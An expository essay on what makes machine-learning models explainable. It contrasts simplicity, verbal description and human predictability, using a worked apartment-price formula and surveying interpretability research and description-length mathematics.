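# What makes a model explainable: simplicity, human-readable description or predictive use

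## Three things people mean by an explainable model

In machine learning and statistics, a model is a function that turns inputs into an output. For example, it might turn the details of a loan application into a credit score, or a photograph into the name of an animal. A training procedure fits the function to past data, after which the function stays fixed. An explainable model is one that a particular person can understand well enough for a particular purpose. Many writers use "interpretable" to mean the same thing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language-processing software, uses the two words interchangeably.

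People want explainable models because ordinary testing is incomplete. It compares a model's outputs with the right answers and reports a score. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that people ask for an explanation when this score leaves out something they care about. For example, a hiring algorithm should pick productive workers but also act ethically and legally, and nobody can write ethics directly into the score. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the demand to problems that engineers cannot state completely. For instance, nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail, so no set of tests can establish that it is safe. They add that many systems, such as software that sorts mail by postal code, need no explanation, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because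 people already trust the system after long use.

Researchers have little agreement about what makes a model explainable. Lipton found that papers often call a model interpretable without defining the word, and Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the field's working standard as "you'll know it when you see it." In practice, people call a model explainable for one of three reasons: it is simple, someone can describe it in words or pictures, or a person given the explanation can predict what the model will do.

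### One formula, three criteria

Suppose an estate agent prices apartments with the following formula, whose coefficients are invented:

price in dollars = 50,000 + 5,000 × floor area in square metres + 20,000 × number of bathrooms

This is about as explainable as a model gets. It is simple, with two inputs and three fixed numbers, and using it takes two multiplications and two additions. A mathematician might instead measure its simplicity by description length, the number of bits needed to write it down. It is also easy to describe in a sentence, since the price is 50,000 dollars plus 5,000 for every square metre and 20,000 for every bathroom. And a reader can predict its output on new inputs. For an apartment of 80 square metres with two bathrooms, the reader adds 50,000, 400,000 and 40,000 to get 490,000 dollars. How well a person can do this is usually called simulatability.

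The formula meets all three criteria, but the criteria are distinct, and with small changes the example can meet one and fail another. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports a prevailing opinion among machine-learning researchers that simple models are more interpretable by definition, and treats it as an assumption that needs testing.

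Anyone can read the remark "larger flats cost more," and it is roughly right as a summary of the formula. But it gives no price for any flat, and it fits countless other formulas just as well, including one that charges ten times as much per square metre. A reader can use it to rank two flats with the same number of bathrooms, but the ranking can be wrong if the number of bathrooms differs. For example, the formula gives a price of 470,000 dollars for 80 square metres with one bathroom and 480,000 dollars for 78 square metres with two.

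Suppose a clerk has, instead of the formula, a table of a million apartments with the price it gave to each. He can state every one of those prices exactly. But unless he compares rows to find the pattern, he can't say how much a bathroom adds or price an apartment that isn't in the table. If he does find the pattern, he has rediscovered the formula and no longer needs the table. A test of whether someone can predict a model therefore has to use inputs that the explanation doesn't list.

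The formula can also stay simple and become unreadable. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, replaces the labels in a small causal model with random strings. The model then looks far less interpretable, though its content is the same. The same change turns the apartment formula into 50,000 + 5,000 × qx + 20,000 × vr. A reader can still compute the output for any pair of numbers but can't tell that the numbers describe apartments. The essay concludes that interpretability is nothing more than linking a model's internal quantities to things outside it. That seems too strong, because someone who can compute every output of the unlabelled formula understands something about it, even if the formula would be no use to an estate agent.

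Prediction is an attractive criterion because a person can fail at it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability methods must produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Even "larger flats cost more" partly meets that standard because it is falsifiable, and the two flats above refute it as a general rule. The formula can be tested much more strictly, because every price it gives could turn out to be wrong.

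### Predicting the world and predicting the model

"Prediction" here can mean predicting the sale price or predicting the model's output. Suppose the 80-square-metre apartment with two bathrooms sells for 550,000 dollars, which is 60,000 away from the formula's prediction. A reader who worked through the formula predicted its output exactly. A neighbour who knows the street but has never seen the formula guesses 550,000, which matches the sale price but misses the formula's output by 60,000.

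Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output, as distinct from predictive accuracy, which is how well the model predicts the world. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) similarly distinguish predictive accuracy from descriptive accuracy, meaning how well an interpretation matches the model. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation task, a person receives an explanation and an input and must state the model's output, regardless of the true answer. In the experiments with New York apartments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked participants to guess the model's output and the true answer separately.

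A model can be easy to predict without being useful. One that prices every apartment at 400,000 dollars is perfectly predictable but nearly worthless to a buyer. Testing whether an explanation helps people predict a model is also difficult when the model is accurate. A person who knows the housing market can predict the outputs by guessing the true prices, and the explanation gets credit for knowledge the person already had. The test must include cases where the model errs to distinguish understanding the model from knowing the market.

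### Understanding a model and understanding the world with it

The word "understanding" is ambiguous in a similar way. In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) distinguishes understanding *of* a model, which is about the model itself, from understanding *with* a model, which is about whatever part of the world the data came from. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) draws the same distinction between "model understanding" and "phenomenon understanding," and holds that computer scientists tend to pursue model understanding.

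Someone who understands the formula knows that one more bathroom raises its output by 20,000 dollars, but an owner who installs a bathroom won't necessarily sell for 20,000 dollars more. Apartments with two bathrooms may tend to be in newer or better-kept buildings, so the bathroom coefficient may include the building's effect on the price. Lipton makes the general point that models are trained to find associations, which are not guaranteed to reflect causes.

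Räz asks only how well people understand the function that a trained model computes, not how well they understand the world through it. He starts there because a person must know something about how a model behaves before asking why it behaves that way. Philosophers dispute whether understanding the world with a model requires understanding the model first. Some hold that researchers already understand neural networks (models built from many layers of simple numerical units) well enough to learn about the world from them, and Räz is among those who have challenged this. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, approaches the dispute by first asking under what conditions such networks give people explanatory understanding at all. Explainability concerns understanding of the model, so people can judge whether a model is explainable without settling that dispute.

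### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

So far the explanation has mostly been the model itself. Often it is something separate, such as a sentence or picture that another program produces, and then it can be wrong about the model. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, a master's thesis (Honegger, 2018), gives a typical example of an explanation for a house price: the house's above-average size raised the price by 50,000, and its excellent location raised it by another 30,000. If this explanation were attached to the apartment formula, the part about size could be right, since ten square metres above the average add exactly 50,000 dollars, but the part about location would be false, because the formula has no input for location. A buyer would probably believe it anyway, because location does affect apartment prices.

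Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other, and Honegger remarks that it is trivial to generate an easily understood explanation with no connection to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg think confusing the two is dangerous. They imagine a judge who receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case.

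They argue that asking people whether an explanation is faithful does not help, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. People's ratings therefore measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg also distrust a more practical test, whether people do their jobs better with the explanation. They describe a fictional system that highlights words in a text to show what mattered to a model. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and ignore the silly ones, and their decisions improve even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model reached its output.

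Asking people to predict the model escapes part of this objection, because the standard is the model's output rather than the user's success at some other task. If the explanation is a small model, a program can replace the people by running both models and counting how often they agree, which researchers call fidelity. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such comparisons assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The table of a million prices is a counterexample, because it agrees with the formula on every apartment it lists but does no arithmetic. Successful prediction is therefore good evidence of what a model computes, but much weaker evidence of how the model computes it.

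They ask for degrees of faithfulness, measured for a given task or region of inputs, because an explanation shorter than the model loses information and will go wrong somewhere. For example, "Larger flats cost more" is faithful to the apartment formula when comparing flats with equal numbers of bathrooms, but unreliable when the numbers differ.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton made the best-known attempt to define what it means to understand how a model works, as opposed to receiving an explanation after the fact. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency, based on whether a person understands the whole model, its parts or the procedure that trained it.

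**Simulatability**, in Lipton's strict version, means that a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. This is more demanding than being able to predict the output by any method. He notes that a large model can still take little work to step through. A decision tree, which reaches its output through a chain of yes-or-no questions, may have thousands of branches, but any single case passes through only a few. The price table is an extreme case because it has a million rows but needs only one lookup.

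**Decomposability** means that each input, number and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The apartment formula meets this standard, but a formula whose inputs are anonymous or are elaborate combinations of other measurements does not. Lipton warns against taking even simple-looking coefficients at face value. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

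**Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a single solution, even on new data, but they have no such guarantee for modern neural networks. A model can have algorithmic transparency and still be too complex for a person to hold in mind, as a linear formula with ten thousand inputs would be.

Lipton concludes from this that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. With enough inputs, rules or branches, any of them can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He therefore asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to define the term first and then show that the model meets the definition.

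### What each kind of evidence can answer

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the ways of checking such a claim by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as forward simulation. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores the model on a formal proxy, such as the number of inputs it uses. This is appropriate once earlier experiments with people have validated the proxy.

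Different parts of the question need different kinds of evidence. Conceptual analysis can clarify what someone is committed to when they call a model explainable, and whether there is any reason to expect people to understand simple models. Mathematics can show what follows from a given definition of simplicity, but it can't prove that fewer bits mean less effort for a human reader. Experiments can show whether particular people predict a particular model's behavior better with an explanation than without one. Tests on neural networks can show whether a description in words or pictures depends on what the network has learned, or would have looked just as good for a network that had learned nothing. Records from hospitals, public agencies and courts can show whether anyone caught an error or made a better decision because they could understand the model.

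## Conceptual analysis: why simple models are understood, and when they are not

Researchers largely agree about which models are easy to understand but disagree about why. Räz therefore starts with models that a standard statistics textbook calls interpretable and looks for what lets people understand them. Most philosophers had instead started with neural networks.

He uses "grasping a model" to mean more than feeling that one understands it, and he takes two tests for it from the philosophy of science. A person passes the first by working out how the output would change if an input changed, and the second by anticipating the general pattern of outputs without calculating, for instance from a graph. Both tests involve predicting the model's outputs, and people can pass either one to a greater or lesser degree.

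### Linear models and decision trees

A linear model with n inputs has the form

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

Here β is a constant, and each w is a weight, which is how much the output rises when that input rises by one. The apartment formula has two inputs, area and bathrooms, with weights of 5,000 and 20,000. Räz argues that people grasp such a model through its form. The inputs make separate contributions, so a reader can consider them one at a time and add up the results. A given change in an input also has the same effect whatever the starting values, which is true only of linear models. Ten more square metres, for example, add 50,000 dollars to the price of any apartment. Someone who knows that the formula is linear can recover all of it from three prices: one for any apartment, one for the same apartment with an extra square metre, and one for the original apartment with an extra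 bathroom.

A decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions and gives a single output for each:

f(X) = c₁ × I(X in R₁) + c₂ × I(X in R₂) + … + cₘ × I(X in Rₘ)

Each R is a region, c is the output there, and I equals 1 if the input lies in the region and 0 otherwise. The training procedure tries splitting the data on every input variable at every available threshold, and keeps the split whose two group averages fit the data best. It repeats this within each group, then removes splits that add too little accuracy for their complexity.

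Suppose a decision tree predicts a price of 330,000 dollars for every apartment of up to 70 square metres. For larger apartments, it predicts 450,000 dollars if they have one bathroom and 500,000 if they have more. The tree is easy to use, but experimenting with a single apartment reveals little about it. Increasing the area from 50 to 60 square metres doesn't change the predicted price, while increasing it from 70 to 71 adds at least 120,000 dollars. A reader has to see how the tree divides all the apartments into groups and then look up the price for each group.

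People can read the partition because every region has a short description, such as "over 70 square metres with one bathroom." Arbitrary rectangles could need much longer descriptions. A small tree can stay readable even with hundreds of inputs, because readers can ignore any input that no split uses. But with enough splits, a tree can reproduce any finite set of data exactly, and then it is no easier to understand than the clerk's table of a million prices.

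Räz looks for a mathematical property shared by linear models and decision trees that could define interpretability. Linear models are smooth, and raising an input always moves the output in the same direction. A tree's output jumps at the splits and can rise and then fall as an input grows. The only functions in both families are constants, such as a model that predicts a price of 400,000 dollars for every apartment. Räz concludes that there are two paradigms of interpretability, because people understand linear models through the form of the function and trees through the form of the partition.

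He has ruled out linearity, smoothness, continuity and monotonicity, but this doesn't prove that the two have nothing in common. The apartment formula and the small tree are both short, for example. Shortness, though, depends on how someone writes a function, which fits his broader point that people understand these models through a particular representation.

### Curves and interactions

Two more general models keep some of this readability. A **generalized additive model** replaces each weight with a curve:

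f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

The training procedure fits one curve at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the curves stop changing. The curve relating a building's age to its price might fall for forty years and then rise for historic buildings. A reader can plot each curve separately, but can't infer its whole shape from one point. An increase in age from ten to twenty years changes the predicted price by the same amount whatever the size of the apartment, because the inputs don't interact.

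**Multivariate adaptive regression splines**, or MARS, allow interactions but use simpler pieces. The pieces are bent lines, which are zero on one side of a threshold and rise in a straight line on the other. For a threshold of 70 square metres they are max(0, area − 70) and max(0, 70 − area). The procedure starts with a constant and repeatedly adds the pair of terms that most improves the fit. A new term can be a bent line or the product of a bent line and a term already in the model. The procedure then removes the terms that matter least. The result has the form

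f(X) = β₀ + β₁h₁(X) + β₂h₂(X) + … + β_M h_M(X)

where every h is a bent line or a product of bent lines. An invented example is

price = 400,000 + 4,000 × max(0, area − 70) − 6,000 × max(0, 70 − area) + 500 × max(0, area − 70) × max(0, bathrooms − 1)

The last term is an interaction. A second bathroom adds nothing to a flat of 70 square metres, 5,000 dollars to one of 80 and 15,000 to one of 100. To read a model like this, a person first groups the terms by the inputs they contain to see which inputs act alone and which act together. They can then plot the groups that contain one or two inputs.

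To decide how many terms to remove, the procedure balances accuracy against complexity, which it measures as the sum of two penalties. One is for the number of variables, as for a linear model, and the other is for the number of splits, as for a tree. Suppose one model has five variables and no splits, and another has two variables and four splits. If a split counts as much as a variable, the first model is simpler, by five to six. If a split counts half as much, the second is simpler, by four to five. According to Räz, no theory determines this relative weight, and people choose it on practical grounds. So even within one well-defined family of models, which model is simplest depends partly on that choice.

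He draws four dimensions of interpretability from the four cases, and neural networks do badly on all of them. Models become harder to understand as they take in more inputs, as they get larger, as the curves for single inputs become less regular, and as interactions involve more inputs or take more complicated forms.

Räz doubts that anyone can combine the dimensions into a single score. A generalized additive model may have very irregular curves but no interactions, while a MARS model has interactions but only bent lines, and it isn't clear which is easier to understand. Counting interactions alone doesn't work either. A small tree can combine several inputs along one path and still be easy to follow, because each step is a yes-or-no split.

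### Whether the concept is any use

If interpretability has no single measure, a sceptic may doubt that the concept is worth keeping. Räz discusses one such sceptic, the philosopher Krishnan, who thinks the word lacks a clear meaning and questions whether interpretability is an important problem in its own right. The second doubt has some force, because someone who worries that a lending model discriminates could compare its decisions for different groups of applicants without understanding the model.

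On meaning, Räz replies with a comparison to mathematical proof. Different theorems need different methods of proof, yet mathematicians can check fairly easily whether a given proof works. He thinks people likewise understand different models in different ways, and that we can state clearly what they understand about each kind of model. This is a good answer for his four models, but the comparison has a weakness. Mathematicians check a proof against rules of inference, whereas Räz mostly accepts other researchers' view that linear models and small trees are interpretable, and then explains why they are. If people misread these models, his analysis would not reveal it.

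To show why understanding a model matters, he points out that people can't challenge its decisions about them unless they know what those decisions are. But an applicant can contest a refused loan while knowing only about that refusal, so this doesn't establish that anyone needs to understand the whole model. His account of linear models suggests a better reason to do so. Comparing groups of applicants tests for a problem someone has already thought of, whereas a person who understands the apartment formula knows what it will do with every apartment. That includes apartments nobody thought to test, such as one with no floor area and no bathroom, which the formula prices at 50,000 dollars.

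### Small models that are hard to read and large ones that are easy

Model size is only one of Räz's dimensions, but it is what people usually mean by simplicity. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), distinguish two ideas of simplicity that scientists often conflate. **Parsimony by components** means having few meaningful parts, such as variables, causes or rules. **Parsimony by constraints** means being able to fit only a few patterns of data. For example, the hypothesis that a new drug has no effect is parsimonious by constraints because any effect would refute it, whereas the hypothesis that the drug has some effect, in either direction and of any size, fits almost any result.

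Models with many parts can often fit many patterns, since each adjustable part lets the model fit more of them. A model can have many parts without this flexibility if the parts are not adjustable. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions.

Dubova and colleagues use **intrinsic interpretability** for roughly what Räz calls understanding of a model, and **external interpretability** for roughly what he calls understanding with a model. They expect models with fewer components to be more intrinsically interpretable, because people can more easily anticipate the patterns a small model will produce and see what each part does.

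But they think simple models only tend to be easier to understand. A nonlinear formula with one adjustable number can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant, so a reader learns very little about its behavior from knowing that it has only one. Neural networks with only two neurons behave in so many ways that researchers have studied them intensively. O'Reilly and Frank's model of working memory has thousands of simulated neurons, but scientists can still learn from it by thinking about brain areas rather than single neurons. That requires knowing some neuroscience, so whether the model is readable may depend on the reader.

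Dubova and colleagues also compare a large sparse model with a small dense one. Only a few of the sparse model's many parameters respond to a given input, while every parameter in the dense model responds to a variety of inputs. Suppose the dense model has 20 parameters and the sparse one has 1,000, of which three respond to any particular apartment. To account for one price, a reader has to follow 20 tangled contributions in the dense model but only three in the sparse one. Each parameter in the sparse model is also easier to interpret, because it responds to only a few kinds of apartment. The sparse model's advantage is clearest for single outputs. To understand how it behaves in general, which is what Räz asks, a reader still has to learn 1,000 parameters unless they fall into groups.

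Dubova and colleagues define intrinsic interpretability by people's *sense* of understanding, and acknowledge that this sense can be wrong. They cite Soyer and Hogarth's finding that academic economists drew faulty conclusions even from a linear regression with a single variable, without noticing.

A reader can understand a simple model and still be misled about the world. Dubova and colleagues take an example from Wagenmakers and colleagues, who examined how the price of a LEGO set relates to the minimum age printed on its box. The estimated relationship can be positive, negative or zero, depending on whether the model also includes variables such as the number and weight of the pieces. A formula with age as its only input is very easy to read, but a toymaker who took its coefficient as the extra amount customers would pay for the same box with a higher age printed on it could get even the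 direction wrong.

That makes simplicity a poor guide to how the world works, but the formula is still easy to explain and isn't wrong for every purpose. A shopper who wants to guess the price and knows only the age on the box has no use for the number of pieces.

### An accurate model that looks wrong

People may also reject a model they fully understand. An online essay that calls most work on explainable AI pointless offers a thought experiment in which a program looks for cancerous cells in microscope images of tissue, using two protein clusters, A and B. Accuracy is measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen cancerous cell scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Cluster A achieves 0.99 and cluster B 0.989, and careful testing supports both figures. The two almost always appear together in cancerous cells. B is big, black and ugly, while A looks harmless even to the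 most skilled oncologist.

An explanation tool now reports that A contributed 51 percent to the program's decision and B 49 percent. A human reviewer marks this explanation as wrong and wants B to have more weight. If the programmers comply, the program will miss slightly more cancers or flag slightly more healthy cells, only to match the reviewer's intuition. The essay argues that anyone who would refuse this trade should also refuse to give up an unknown amount of accuracy for explainability in general.

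A commenter replied that the program relying more on A was already explainable. Its programmers can name the feature it uses and show that cells with that feature are more likely to be cancerous. Some people just don't like the explanation. The commenter seems right. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the reviewer is complaining that the explanation is implausible. Giving B more weight would make it more plausible but wouldn't help anyone understand the program better. So the thought experiment is an argument against choosing a model by intuition, but it isn't an example of sacrificing accuracy for explainability.

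The reply needs a qualification, because the oncologist can't recognize cluster A. The oncologist could predict the program's output from a list of the clusters in each cell, but with only the image would have to rely on B. That would work for nearly every cancerous cell and fail on the rare ones that contain one cluster without the other. The program is therefore more explainable to someone with a tool that marks A than to someone with only a microscope.

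The reviewer's suspicion might also have merit, because tests on images from one laboratory can't rule out that A is a by-product of that laboratory's equipment. It would make sense to check A on images from another laboratory before deciding whether to change the weights.

### Why a perfect copy explains nothing

These cases make simplicity look like an unreliable sign that people will understand a model. Being able to predict a model's output isn't enough for understanding either, since anyone who has a neural network can predict its output perfectly by running it, without understanding it.

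In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a version of this argument for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks by the causes at work inside them. Their "straightforward explanation" of an output is the complete record of the calculations that produced it from the input. Such a record exists for every network and every input. It is faithful, since it consists of the network's own calculations, and it even counts as a formal proof that the network gives output y for input x. It is also falsifiable, because repeating the arithmetic could reveal a mistake. But for a large network the record is enormous, and reading it would not help anyone understand the output.

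A companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), describes the same problem across the field. Researchers know every weight in a network and can measure or alter any part of it exactly, yet they don't understand it. They are like a physicist who can see and move every particle in the universe but still can't explain the weather.

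To say what is missing, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues" from several traditions in the philosophy of science. A virtue in this sense is a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. They then score the straightforward explanation, with these results among others:

| Virtue | What it means | Does the straightforward explanation have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It gives a high probability to the data already known | Yes |
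| Precision | It rules out many possible observations | Yes |
| Falsifiability | Its predictions could turn out to be wrong | Yes |
| Consistency | It contains no contradiction | Yes |
| Unification | It connects separate observations | No |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general laws or principles | No |
| Simplicity | It has few parts, a short description or a short program | No |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that nobody had when devising it | No |
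| Being hard to vary | Small changes make it worse | No |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important, and they conclude that the straightforward explanation fails for lack of simplicity.

"Hard to vary" is the least familiar item, and it comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves every year while her daughter Persephone is with Hades. This is falsifiable, and the fact that Australia has its summer during the Greek winter refutes it. But a storyteller could swap in other gods and another quarrel and keep exactly the same predictions. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis tilts relative to its orbit, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for half of the year. Every detail there does some work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the idea into a score for an explanation E:

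hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − k(E)

Here k is some measure of complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score.

Under this definition, how hard an explanation is to vary depends heavily on its simplicity. Replacing Demeter with Hera barely changes the myth's accuracy or complexity, so the possibility of that swap doesn't count against the myth. But an editor could raise the myth's score by cutting details about the gods and keeping the prediction that winter comes once a year, and that does count against it.

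It is also doubtful that the straightforward explanation fails on this virtue. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate it poorly because a small change to one of the network's weights rarely affects how well the network performs. But a calculation with the changed weight would usually no longer match the original network's outputs exactly, so it would describe that network slightly less accurately, even if it did the task equally well.

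A larger problem with their argument is that the example can't show that simplicity is the virtue that matters, because by their own scoring the straightforward explanation lacks all three of the most important virtues. Fruitfulness is an obvious alternative. The record of one calculation gives no prediction for any other input, just as one row of the price table gives no price for any other apartment. Someone who judges explanations by whether they allow prediction can therefore say that this one fails.

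A full copy of the network makes a stronger argument than the record of a single run. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define fruitfulness as the probability that an explanation assigns to future data, and a full copy gives the right output for every future input. The copy also has what they call explanatory faithfulness, because its intermediate steps and outputs both match the network's. But a researcher who already has the network learns nothing from the copy.

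So being able to predict a model perfectly by *some* means is not enough to understand it. This doesn't refute the idea that a model is explainable if a *person* can predict it, because here a computer makes the predictions. The strict definition of simulatability already requires that a person can work through the model in a reasonable time, and nobody could do that for a large network without the computer.

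A time limit won't exclude every such case. A clerk might work through a small network by hand in an afternoon and get the right output without knowing what the network does. But the clerk would fail Räz's second test. If someone asked whether the output tends to rise or fall as a certain input grows, the clerk would have to start calculating again. A prediction test can therefore rule out both the copy and the clerk if it limits how much people may calculate and includes questions about general patterns as well as single outputs.

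On this view, simplicity matters because it lets people predict what a model will do with little effort. Simplicity can also be a sign of truth, which is its role among the explanatory virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention conspiracy theories, which do well on several virtues because they often account for odd facts and connect everything to one hidden cause. But these theories need many extra assumptions to explain away contrary evidence, which is a reason to doubt them. The truth of a full copy of a network is not in doubt, so if simplicity would improve on the copy, it must be because it helps people understand the network.

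The copy must have some fault besides its length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think of explanations as compressed descriptions of data, but they point out that compressing a file into a zip archive doesn't obviously make it easier to understand. Compressing a network's weights to half the size would likewise give a shorter description that was, if anything, harder to read. They conclude that an explanation has to compress data in a way that helps people understand it, which depends on what concepts a person already has and what the person wants to do. They list three measures of simplicity: the number of parts, the description length and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. These can rank explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that finding the right one for interpretability is still an open question.

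One method they favor, called compact proofs, measures simplicity by how much computation an explanation saves. Researchers use an explanation of a network to prove a guarantee about its accuracy, then count how much computation it takes to check the proof. The full copy corresponds to a brute-force proof, in which the computer runs the network on every possible input. This gives an exact guarantee but takes an enormous amount of computation. If an explanation captures real structure in the network, the computer can skip many of those runs and still establish a useful guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations led to stronger guarantees and shorter proofs. However, a proof that a computer can check quickly may still be unreadable to a person.

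## What mathematics says about simplicity and explanation

Mathematicians usually measure a model's simplicity by its description length in bits, which depends on the language they write it in. Suppose someone wants to send the sale prices of a million apartments to a colleague who already knows their floor areas and numbers of bathrooms. Each price takes 20 bits, enough for any whole-dollar amount up to about a million, so the full list takes 20 million bits. The sender could instead transmit the apartment formula, followed by the difference between each price and the formula's output. If the formula takes 200 bits and is never wrong by more than 32,000 dollars, each difference fits in 16 bits, and the whole message takes about 16 million bits.

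Statisticians call this a two-part code. Its length is

L(M) + L(D|M)

Here L(M) is the length of the model M in bits, and L(D|M) is the number of extra bits the receiver needs to recover the data D once they have the model. A more complicated model is worth sending only if it reduces L(D|M) by more than it increases L(M).

The two-part code also shows when an explanation only sounds short. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* repeats Robert Heinlein's quip that the simplest explanation of anything is "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." Blaming the witch for the apartment prices doesn't tell the colleague a single price, so the sender still has to send all 20 million bits. Yudkowsky likewise notes that the accusation doesn't shorten the rest of the message. The sentence itself is short only because English speakers already know what a witch is, whereas a computer program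 would have to describe people, motives and magic.

### Simple in one language and not in another

To avoid depending on English, mathematicians use **Kolmogorov complexity**, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. This still depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. Suppose the shortest Python program for some function is 1,000 bits long. Someone who prefers another language can write a Python interpreter in it and put that in front of the program. If the interpreter takes c bits, the function needs at most about 1,000 + c bits in the new language. The same argument works in the other direction, so for a large enough c,

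|K₁(f) − K₂(f)| ≤ c

for every function f, where K₁ and K₂ are its complexities in the two languages. This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff and Kolmogorov discovered independently.

The constant c hardly matters for a function that needs a billion bits, but it can matter a great deal for anything a person might read. If c is 10,000, a formula that takes 200 bits in one language can be shorter than a tree that takes 2,000, yet longer than the same tree in another language. For any single function, someone could even design a language in which its program is one bit long.

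The theorem also covers only languages that can express every program, and many of the forms in which people write models can't. For example, one English sentence can state the parity rule for 20 bits, which outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A decision tree that splits on one bit at a time has to check all 20, because flipping any bit changes the output, so it has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. If branches could rejoin, 39 splits would be enough, since they would only need to track whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. Adding a 21st bit doubles the size of the tree but changes only one word of the English sentence. So whether parity is simple or complex depends on the language used to describe it.

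### Short rules and accurate predictions

Description length does have a proven connection with predictive accuracy. Suppose a rule that takes L bits to write gets all m training examples right, and the examples are independent draws from the same source as future cases. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on future cases is at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

For a 100-bit rule that fits 10,000 examples, with δ = 0.05, the numerator is 69.3 + 3.0 = 72.3. Dividing by 10,000 shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the rule is wrong on at most about 0.7 percent of new cases.

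The proof limits the chance that a bad rule fits all the examples by luck. If a rule is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases, its chance of getting all m examples right is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, and so below e^(−εm). If ε is the bound above, this chance is less than δ × 2^(−L). If no codeword is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−L) for all the rules add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). So the chance that at least one rule fits all the examples but exceeds its own error bound is at most δ.

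This proof doesn't depend on what the rules look like. Someone has to choose the code before seeing the data, but they can give the 100-bit codewords to readable formulas or to tangled networks with random weights and get the same guarantee. The parity rule shows that the bound has little to do with understanding. In a code that uses at least one bit for each leaf of a tree, parity needs more than a million bits, and with 10,000 examples the bound is about 73, which is useless for an error rate that can't exceed 1. A code that gives parity 100 bits lowers the bound to 0.7 percent without changing any of the rule's predictions.

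Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, discuss what such results imply for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. They reply to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, who proposed an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses and, he argued, learns just as well. They answer that his algorithm isn't well defined, because there may be infinitely many descriptions and therefore no most complex one. But they agree with him that the mathematics gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, and they quote Judea Pearl's 1978 statement that "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility." Successful learning depends instead on having a limited number of candidates that includes the right one.

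They defend the preference for short rules on practical grounds instead. Complexity can't go below zero, so a learner who knows nothing about the target can begin with the shortest rules and allow longer ones until the right rule is among them. That's a good reason for a learning program to start with short rules, but it has no bearing on whether a person can follow the rule the program ends up with.

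### Why counting parameters doesn't work

Researchers often count a model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, instead of its bits. The count can be far too low. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) gives a smooth function with a single parameter α that can reproduce any set of data as closely as anyone likes, whether the data are prices, sounds or images:

f(x) = sin²(2^(τx) × arcsin √α)

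The function stores the data in the digits of its parameter, α. Multiplying by 2^(τx) moves the binary digits τx places to the left, and sin² ignores whole multiples of π, so each new value of x makes the function read a different stretch of digits. To store 1,000 values at 8 bits each, α has to be accurate to about 8,000 bits, as many as the values themselves take up. The function is therefore complex when measured by description length, though it has only one parameter. It also can't predict anything new, because beyond the last stored value it reads out whatever digits happen to come next.

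The number of parameters can also greatly overstate a model's complexity. As a model gains parameters, it often begins to fit accidents in the training data and does worse on new cases, up to the point where it has just enough parameters to fit every training example. When researchers make the model larger still, its error on new cases often falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent.

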